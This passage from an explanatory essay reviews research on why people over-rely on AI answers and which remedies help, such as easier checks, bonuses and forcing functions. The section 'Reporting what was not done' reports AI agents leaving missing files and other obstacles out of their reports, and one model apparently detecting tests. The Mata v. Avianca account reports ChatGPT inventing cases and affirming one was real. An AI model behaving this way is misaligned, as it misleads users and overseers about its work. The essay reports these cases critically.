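Students nearly always ignored irrelevant responses, but they followed wrong ones almost as often as right ones, and the difference could be due to chance. Their overall reliance was low partly because they ignored good advice, so it does not show that they could recognise bad advice. They still followed wrong answers less often than people did in Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment.

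Following good advice did not help much either. Students who followed a correct and relevant response got the quiz question right 50 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for those who ignored one. For example, two students asked for the formula relating heat to entropy, and both received the correct one. One divided by 293 and got the right answer, while the other divided by 20, apparently using the temperature in Celsius instead of kelvin.

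The table depends on labels that another AI model, GPT-4o, gave the conversations. Its labels agreed with human ones in just over 85 percent of the cases people checked, so a group of only 56 could contain many errors. Seventeen of the 30 students who supposedly followed a wrong response still got the question right. Some of those responses were probably right after all, or wrong about something that didn't affect the answer.

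Zheng and colleagues did not measure how much the students cared about the quiz, so the study can't show whether students rely on AI more for work they find pointless. The low reliance may have had little to do with how much they cared. Most students were new to ChatGPT in 2023, and they had spent eight weeks with human helpers they trusted before the chatbot replaced them. A student who has used chatbots for years and is doing compulsory homework alone might behave quite differently.

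### When caring is not enough

Someone who cares a lot about a task may still be unable to tell whether an answer is right. Fifty-eight of the people Lee and colleagues surveyed said they had trouble judging AI output, for example because they did not know the language of a translation or enough mathematics. One participant did not know how to improve a document written with ChatGPT's help, even after colleagues had criticised it. In terms of the rule for when to check an answer, these people have a very low chance of catching an error, so higher stakes would give them a reason to find an expert rather than reread the answer themselves.

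Other people cannot spare the time. One salesperson in the survey risked losing the job if they missed a daily quota, so they used AI to save time and had little time to think about the results. The stakes were high, but they depended on how much work got done and hardly at all on its accuracy. Most of the experiments on stakes paid people for correct answers, which does not reproduce this situation. A doctor or caseworker with too many cases might care deeply about every one and still have only a few minutes for each.

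Some lawyers have filed court papers with invented citations, despite having the training and a strong reason to check them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a US federal court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer who had used ChatGPT told the court he had not known it could invent cases. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes.

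That lawyer's account describes over-trust rather than a lack of concern. But lawyers have continued to file invented citations since the problem became widely known, and ignorance is a less convincing explanation for the later cases. Some of those lawyers may have been in a hurry or assumed that a colleague had checked. These cases also include only lawyers who were caught filing false citations, so they can't show how many others the threat of punishment made more careful.

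One lawyer in the survey had noticed that ChatGPT tended to make up information to agree with whatever point the user was making, so they spent valuable time verifying what it said about the law. The lawyer in *Mata* could have done the same check in a legal database within minutes.

Lee and colleagues also warn against saving critical thinking for important tasks. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automating routine work leaves people to handle the exceptions without the practice they need. On this view, a worker who sensibly ignores small errors in unimportant summaries may be worse at finding a large error in an important one. The worry is reasonable, but the survey does not test it, and checking trivial summaries may not be very good practice for checking a contract.

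### Responsibility and blame

People at work may worry about being blamed for a mistake as well as about making it. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2023) tested this in an experiment with experienced managers. Each manager made a sales forecast after receiving advice from either a human marketing expert or an AI. The researchers also varied whether the manager could plausibly blame the adviser if the forecast turned out badly. In their account, a manager can blame an adviser whom senior colleagues respect, but gains little by blaming one with a poor reputation.

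Managers who could not share responsibility focused on forecasting accurately. Those who could share it used the advice partly to protect themselves. They preferred to share responsibility with human advisers, unless they found the AI socially competent, meaning easy to interact with. But an adviser's good reputation is also a reason to expect good advice, so it is hard to separate the wish to be right from the wish to have someone to blame.

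If managers do behave this way, higher stakes could give those who fear a costly error more reason to check the advice, but make those who fear blame feel safer following it unchanged. Johnson suggested a similar explanation for the extra overreliance in the high-stakes group. Managers may also find modern chatbots easier to blame than older forecasting software, because chatbots converse much more easily.

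*Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* (Gazit, Arazy and Hertz, 2023) found that responsibility can also push people away from AI. In the study, 806 participants chose between a human and an algorithmic adviser for a medical or financial decision. They saw the human advisers as more responsible, which made them more likely to prefer a human. Making it harder to pass responsibility to the adviser changed how responsible they considered the human, but not how responsible they considered the algorithm.

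This work was an experiment on which adviser people choose, and it did not test whether they could tell good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith misdescribe it as a survey of managers in which the pressure of responsibility led to less appropriate reliance on AI. The experiment's results may instead help explain why people in the experiment by Filiz and colleagues turned down an algorithm more often when a decision was serious.

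AI agents, which carry out whole tasks with little supervision, make responsibility less clear. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* describes a working paper on more than 1,200 managers, who were 16 percent worse at spotting mistakes by AI agents and 44 percent more likely to depend on others to double-check the agents' work. They also blamed the AI when things went wrong, but readily took responsibility for the mistakes of people they supervised. The managers were not necessarily careless in missing more mistakes, since AI mistakes may be harder to spot than human ones.

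Relying on others to check can be sensible. One person in the survey by Lee and colleagues used ChatGPT to write marketing campaigns and left the checking to another part of the team. This works as long as the people doing the checking know that nobody has checked the text yet.

### Ten minutes of help with fractions

Caring less about a task might make people rely on AI more, but using AI could also make people less willing to put in effort. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility in three experiments with 1,222 people.

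In the first experiment, participants solved 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3, with or without an AI assistant in a sidebar. The assistant, based on GPT-5, already had each problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and get the right answer at once. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. People could skip any problem, and they knew that skipping it or getting it wrong wouldn't affect their pay. The second experiment was similar, and the third used reading-comprehension questions.

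The table shows the results for the last three questions, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, although in the second and largest experiment this difference could easily be due to chance.

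The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this test without knowing any fractions. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and six of the 191 with it, which left the group without AI more capable. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the AI appeared, and the researchers excluded similar shares of both groups. The gap in solved problems was six points, down from 17 in the first experiment.

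Skipping is also an imperfect measure of persistence. People who had copied the AI's answers had practised less, so the last problems were probably harder for them, and a person may skip a hard problem without caring any less about it. In the second experiment, people who had used AI correctly solved about 79 percent of the problems they attempted, compared with about 83 percent for the others, so giving up explained only part of the difference between the groups. Losing the assistant without warning may also have annoyed people, and that annoyance might pass quickly.

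At the end of the second experiment, people with access to AI said how they had mainly used it.

| Use of AI | People | Solved afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Had no access to AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

The people who asked the AI for answers did worst, but they chose to use it that way. They may have cared less about the problems from the start, which would explain both the copying and the skipping. The groups had done about equally well on a test before the AI appeared, which counts against this explanation, but that test had only three easy problems and may not have shown who would give up on harder ones.

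Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why AI might reduce persistence. Getting answers in seconds may make ordinary work feel slow and laborious, and people who never struggle with a problem may not find out what they can do alone. In the cost-benefit model, the first effect would make people accept more AI answers even if they cared about the task as much as before, because the task would seem to take more effort.

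The second is relevant to the survey by Lee and colleagues, in which less self-confident people reported less critical thinking. If relying on AI leaves people unsure of their own ability, low self-confidence could be a result of heavy AI use as well as a cause of it. But the fraction experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards, so they can't show that a year of office work with AI has this effect. They also measured what people do without AI, which may differ from how carefully they check its answers.

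### Motivation on the next task

*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect in four online experiments with 3,562 people. The tasks included writing a Facebook post, an email and a performance review for a subordinate. Some people used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both without help.

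Using ChatGPT improved the work on the first task, but the improvement did not carry over to the second. When people went from working with AI to working alone, they felt more in control, but their intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) fell 11 percent and their boredom rose 20 percent (Fortune, 2025). On a seven-point questionnaire, a fall from 5.0 to 4.45 would be an 11 percent drop.

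Intrinsic motivation is only one reason for caring about a task. An accountant may find a tax return boring and still want every figure to be right, because a client depends on it or because a mistake would be embarrassing. The fall in motivation therefore doesn't show that people cared less about accuracy. It also appeared on the second task, which they did alone, so it isn't evidence that they checked the AI's work less carefully on the first.

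The result suggests another way to read the survey answers about trivial tasks. Workers may use AI for a task because the task is dull, or they may find the task dull because they have already used AI and now find working alone tedious. A survey at a single point in time can't distinguish these, and both could be true of the same worker. Someone who gets bored working without AI has a reason to use it for the next task too, even one they used to enjoy.

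Other research has found the opposite effect on motivation. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments that found AI-assisted teaching motivated students more than conventional teaching did. The two sets of findings may be compatible, since a system that gives feedback and lets students choose what to do next leaves them more to do than one that writes the email for them. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* likewise reports that giving people a passive role early in creative work can reduce their satisfaction and the quality of the result. In the second fractions experiment, people who asked for hints went on to skip fewer problems than those who asked for answers, but they may already have been keener to learn.

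## What can designers, employers and AI systems do about it?

Ways to reduce overreliance include making answers easier to check, rewarding people for checking, correcting their expectations of the AI system, and changing what it tells them. Which of these works depends on whether people over-trust the system or care little about the task.

### Making mistakes easier to see

According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, an explanation helps little if checking it takes as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in three studies with the same kind of maze they later used to test bonuses.

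Each maze had four exits, and a simulated AI suggested one, which was right 80 percent of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake. To keep trust from affecting the results, the researchers gave the AI no name, did not reveal its accuracy and gave no feedback after the practice rounds.

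In Study 1 (340 participants), highlighting made no reliable difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions on small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). On large mazes (50 by 50), the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were nearly six times as high without highlighting as with it, if the published estimates are in log-odds. This fits the cost-benefit account, because small mazes are quick to solve without help, but in a large one, following a highlighted line is much easier than finding the exit.

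In Study 2, another 170 people received the route as written directions ("left, up, right"). The directions contained the same information as the highlighting but were tedious to follow, and they worked no better than no explanation. Study 3 used large mazes and made the AI's mistakes more obvious.

| Shown with the AI's suggestion | People | Wrong suggestions accepted, compared with suggestion alone |
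|---|---|---|
| Written directions | 85 | No reliable difference |
| Highlighted route | 85 | Fewer |
| Highlighted route that stops at the wall | 16 | Fewer |
| Highlighted route that turns blue after the wall | 15 | None accepted |

The last result is striking but comes from only 15 people, who each saw about three wrong suggestions. Even if nearly one person in five would sometimes accept such a suggestion, a group of 15 could still include none of them. Vasconcelos and colleagues also recruited some of the groups later instead of assigning everyone at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

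Chatbots rarely expose their mistakes like this. A program that can tell that its route crosses a wall could choose a different route, and a chatbot's explanation of a wrong answer usually supports that answer. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer. A summary that links each figure to the sentence it came from would be closer to the blue line, because a reader could compare the two in seconds. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased it.

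Users also seem to want this kind of help. In a fifth study, 76 people put a monetary value on the maze explanations. They gave higher values when the explanations were easy to follow and when the mazes were hard.

### Paying people to work alone

Holstein and colleagues tested whether paying people for independent work would make them rely less on AI. In their model, the bonus that exactly offsets the temptation to accept the AI's answer equals the effort of solving the problem divided by the person's chance of solving it correctly. For the user in the earlier example, who is right 90 percent of the time and spends 0.05 units of effort, that is about 0.056.

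In their experiment, 180 people had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence level, which ranged from very low to very high. They could accept the answer or classify the photograph themselves, in which case the AI's answer disappeared.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three pay schemes, each worth at most £1.80. The first paid only for correct answers. The second paid less for correct answers but added a fixed bonus for each photograph people classified correctly on their own. The third offered a larger bonus, but only for photographs on which the AI had low confidence.

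| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for any correct answer | £0.06 | £0.03 | £0.03 |
| Bonus for a correct answer reached alone | None | £0.03 | £0.06, on some photographs |
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to work alone, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

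Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance but barely affected accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report the differences in accuracy as highly significant, which is hard to reconcile with the experiment's size. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and with 60 people in each group, chance often produces differences that small. The fall in reliance is much too large to be due to chance.

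Some of that fall was only apparent. Participants described choosing to work alone when they already agreed with the AI, to collect the bonus. The experiment could not distinguish people who copied the AI's answer from those who reached it independently, so the 45.4 percent includes some independent work. But a company that introduced a fixed bonus and measured only how often people accepted AI answers directly would overestimate the bonus's effect.

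The bonuses also discouraged people from accepting good advice.

| Photographs on which | Accepted directly, no bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| People usually do better than the AI | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| People and the AI do about equally well | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| The AI usually does better than people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |

Even without a bonus, people accepted the AI's answer far more often when the AI was better at the task than they were. Seeing the AI's confidence probably helped, but the experiment can't show how much because everyone saw it. The largest reductions in acceptance came on photographs where accepting the answer was sensible or at least harmless. On photographs where people usually do better than the AI, the targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9 to 57.3 percent. An employer would hope for this result, but 60 people per group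 is too few to be sure of it.

The targeted bonus also slowed people down, partly because they found the work more mentally demanding. Multiplying the average number of photographs by the average accuracy gives roughly 15.4 correct answers in five minutes with the targeted bonus, 16.3 with no bonus and 17.0 with the fixed bonus. An employer who needs as many correct answers as possible might therefore prefer the fixed bonus, although Holstein and colleagues consider it the one that failed.

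A targeted bonus also depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. If the AI is confident and wrong, nobody earns anything extra for catching the mistake. One alternative is to plant known errors and pay people for finding them. Airport security software already does something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage. People would earn nothing by copying the AI's answer, but the planted errors would have to resemble real ones.

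### Making people think first

Designers can also make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs, called cognitive forcing functions, with 199 people. Depending on the design, people had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or click to ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's suggestions did.

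As Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the results, people using these designs also followed correct suggestions less often, and they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The dislike is understandable, since the designs work by removing the convenience that makes people want an AI's help. It also gives companies that compete for users a reason not to adopt the designs.

People with a high need for cognition benefited more from forced thinking than others did, which is a problem for a remedy aimed at people who don't think enough. A designer can make someone wait 30 seconds but can't make them spend the time on the problem, and a person with no interest in the answer may look at their phone instead. The result doesn't show what happens when someone who normally enjoys thinking has no interest in a particular task.

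Ibrahim and colleagues recommend milder kinds of friction, such as an extra click or a disclaimer at an important moment. They also suggest removing typing indicators and word-by-word output, which make a chatbot seem more human. These changes require very little effort from users, but their effect may fade. Most people have learned to dismiss cookie notices without reading them, and they would probably do the same with a "Have you checked this answer?" box that appeared after every reply.

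### Showing writers how much they have borrowed

Forcing functions suit questions with a definite answer. For essays and reports, Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, built an editor that shows writers how closely their text resembles the AI's but doesn't block anything. Writers paste in any AI output they have used, and bars beside the draft update as they type to show how similar the two texts are in words, structure, meaning and tone.

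The idea came from an experiment in which 47 people answered two questions about an O. Henry short story, one analytical and one creative. People who saw an AI suggestion wrote answers closer to it in vocabulary, structure and tone than people who did not. The differences were small. On a scale from 0 to 1, vocabulary overlap with the suggestion averaged 0.108 for people who saw it and 0.093 for those who did not. Of the 37 people who said they had used the suggestion, 22 said it gave them direction and only 10 mentioned wording, so some may not have noticed how much they had taken from it.

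The effect came mainly from the analytical question, for which the AI supplied a full answer. For the creative question it supplied just bullet points, and only tone became reliably more similar. Welzel and Vincent suggest that giving writers outlines instead of finished text may leave them more freedom. That seems likely, but the type of question could also explain the difference, because the AI gave only one kind of help with each question.

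Only four students have tried the editor. One noticed a bar jump after pasting in some text, and another tried to make the bars "go lower, like down, down". A third looked at them and concluded, "I could rely more on it". All three are reasonable uses. Welzel and Vincent present the editor as an aid to reflection rather than a way to police students.

The bars measure only resemblance, though, so a student who wanted low bars could paraphrase an AI's mistakes without checking any of them. Welzel and Vincent acknowledge this gap and call what they measure "adoption" rather than overreliance. They consider adoption a concern when writers don't realise how much the AI has shaped their text, when the task was meant to elicit their own reasoning, or when the text misrepresents their views.

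### Telling people what to expect

Over-trust is a mistaken belief, so the natural remedy is better information. This has worked in at least one study, the lie-detection experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues. Once people learned how poor their AI adviser was, its advice no longer made them less accurate.

General warnings are less promising. Colombatto and colleagues warned participants that AI systems make mistakes, but the participants still left out key information. Chloe over-trusted the chatbot that prepared her tables even though she already knew it made some mistakes. She needed a figure for how often it made them, which a general warning would not include.

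A performance figure is useful only if it refers to a task the user recognises. Ibrahim and colleagues ask what a score of 85 percent on MMLU, a standard test of language models' knowledge, could mean to an ordinary user. They propose short reports on how a model is likely to perform and suggest that AI-literacy courses could include them. They also want developers to tell users when a model has changed. This would help with learned trust, because users may otherwise judge a new model by months of experience with an old one.

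Reports of a chatbot's error rate would be hard to keep accurate, because the rate differs between tasks and users, and a new version may arrive before anyone has measured the last one properly. People also don't always act on what they know. A course on AI would do little for a lawyer who already knows that chatbots invent citations but is in too much of a hurry to check them.

### Uncertainty that users can act on

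An AI system may be better placed than a general report to warn users about a particular answer, because it has more information about that answer. People read a plain statement as a confident one, according to Ibrahim and colleagues, and training can make the problem worse. Human raters often prefer answers that sound confident, whether or not they are right, and models are trained on those preferences. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest penalising unwarranted certainty during training.

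AI systems can help reduce over-trust by hedging doubtful answers. Welzel and Vincent describe an experiment by Kim and others in which people were less likely to accept a wrong answer when it contained a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depended on the phrasing. Hedging every answer would remove this benefit, because users could no longer tell which answers were doubtful.

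The system would help more by pointing to the part most worth checking. Suppose the chatbot that prepares tables for Ana, Ben and Chloe marks 20 tables in every 100 as doubtful, including eight of the ten faulty ones. A marked table then has a 40 percent chance of being wrong. Ben loses two hours to a missed error, so if a check catches 80 percent of errors, checking a marked table would save him an expected 0.4 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.64 hours. That is more than the half hour the check takes, so he now has a reason to check the marked tables, when before he had no reason to check any. He would pass on about 3.6 faulty tables in every 100 instead of ten.

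Ana would become less thorough. Only two of the 80 unmarked tables are wrong, so a half-hour check of one would save her only 0.2 hours on average, and she would sensibly stop checking them. She would then pass on about 3.6 faulty tables, up from two. She would still save time overall, because she would spend 40 fewer hours checking and lose about 16 hours to the extra errors. But if someone else had to deal with those errors, that person would be worse off than before the chatbot started marking uncertain tables.

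All this assumes the marks are accurate. If the chatbot marked tables at random, Ben would waste time on them, and Ana might stop checking the rest for no good reason.

### Reporting what was not done

AI agents carry out long tasks and then report on them, and many users read only the report. If the report leaves out a problem, the user may have no sign that anything needs checking. For example, an agent adding up a year's invoices could fail to open the file for March and give a total that omits that month without saying so. Even a careful reader who checked the addition might find no error.

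Recent models still fail to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that the new models did this more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception". On most other alignment tests, the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra.

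The instructions OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. This is encouraging because adding instructions is much cheaper than retraining a model. But people who use the same models in other products may not benefit unless those products have similar instructions.

The tests may also understate the problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than its predecessor did, and argues that such tests will become more misleading over time. If a model reports obstacles more carefully when it detects a test, users will see more omissions than the published results suggest. The tests could instead overstate the problem, since an artificial test could provoke omissions that are rare in ordinary work.

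Omissions, like other unnoticed errors, make a system look more reliable than it is. An honest report of failure may put some users off a system that is more trustworthy than its rivals.

### Which remedy for which cause?

The table shows how, under the rule for when to check an answer, Ben and Chloe would respond to different remedies. Both skip the half-hour check.

| Remedy | Ben (little to lose) | Chloe (over-trusts) |
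|---|---|---|
| Tell them that 10% of tables are wrong | Still doesn't check | Checks |
| Make a missed error cost ten hours | Checks | Still doesn't check, since it already does |
| Pay for each check, at more than 20 minutes' wages | Checks | Checks |
| Cut a check from 30 minutes to five | Checks | Checks |
| Mark the doubtful tables | Checks the marked ones | Checks the marked ones if she thinks at least 1 in 16 is wrong |

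Making checks quicker works for both Ben and Chloe, which is a strong argument for trying it first. An employer often can't tell whether a worker is more like Ben or Chloe, and with a five-minute check it wouldn't need to. Paying for checks also works for both, but the employer then has to make sure people do them, as Holstein and colleagues' fixed bonus showed.

The table leaves out people who can't recognise a mistake however long they look, such as someone checking a translation in a language they don't know. They need a second translator or a tool that can test the answer. The table also leaves out people who accept answers from habit. A reminder at the right moment might be enough for them, which is probably the strongest argument for mild friction.

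### What AI developers say about reliance

Developers have to decide how much reliance their systems should encourage. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how its models should behave, Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. If someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn how to write it, Claude can provide it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their skills. Claude may also give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

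Anthropic's constitution compares healthy reliance on AI for factual questions to relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, whose claims most people can't verify. Anthropic considers such reliance appropriate if the source is reliable and people's trust responds to how reliable it is. This is close to Lee and See's idea of calibrated trust in automation.

Since October 2025, OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has discouraged language that could foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. It also calls for models to express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. By that standard, a model should warn someone who is about to act on a doubtful drug dose, but need not flag a doubtful film date.

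Anthropic's test, whether users would endorse their reliance on reflection, separates over-trust from low investment. Ben would endorse his because he knows the error rate and has better things to do, while Chloe would not, because she would check if she knew the error rate too. But the test covers only the user's own interests, and someone else may receive Ben's faulty tables. These documents also describe only what the companies intend, and the unreported obstacles in OpenAI's tests show that a model's behaviour can get worse from one version to the next.

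### Is it paternalistic to slow people down?

If Ben has good reasons not to check, a designer who forces him to is overriding a sensible decision. So is a designer who makes someone answer three questions before getting a quick birthday poem or a film recommendation.

Holstein and colleagues note that the extra mental work friction creates may also be harder for people with cognitive differences and those working in a second language, and that less experienced workers may struggle to judge when their own opinion adds anything. They argue that employers who demand more thought should pay for it and involve workers in designing the scheme. In their experiment, the targeted bonus required more thought but did not raise the maximum pay.

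The best reply to the charge of paternalism is that someone other than the user may suffer. If Ben would lose two hours to a faulty table and a colleague would lose another ten, a half-hour check saves the two of them nearly an hour on average. The check is worthwhile for the pair if the colleague would lose more than about four and a quarter hours. Making Ben check is then no more paternalistic than making a driver stop at a red light. But this reply doesn't apply to the birthday poem, and it doesn't justify friction on every answer.

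Another reply is that people who never check an AI's output may lose the ability to do so. Holstein and colleagues suggest that paying workers to stay mentally involved could protect their skills, but their experiment lasted minutes, so it provides no evidence either way. Protecting a skill is closer to paternalism when the skill matters only to the worker than when an employer or a patient depends on it.

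The case for friction also changes as AI improves. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that overreliance will still matter when AI systems rarely make mistakes, because better systems make more convincing mistakes that are harder to detect. That is probably true, but it supports only some of the remedies. If people are unlikely to find an error by looking, making them look longer mostly wastes their time. The argument better supports building tools that expose errors and reserving slow, expensive checks for work in which a rare mistake would do great damage.

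A sensible compromise is to add friction only when an answer starts to affect other people. An email program could ask users to check an AI-written summary when they send it to a client, but not when they save it to their own notes. Chatbots usually have no information about how their answers will be used, but they could ask who will use a document before writing it. The office worker who forwards an unread summary might answer that question carelessly too, but even a careless reply like "the board" would give the chatbot reason to mark the figures it was least confident in.
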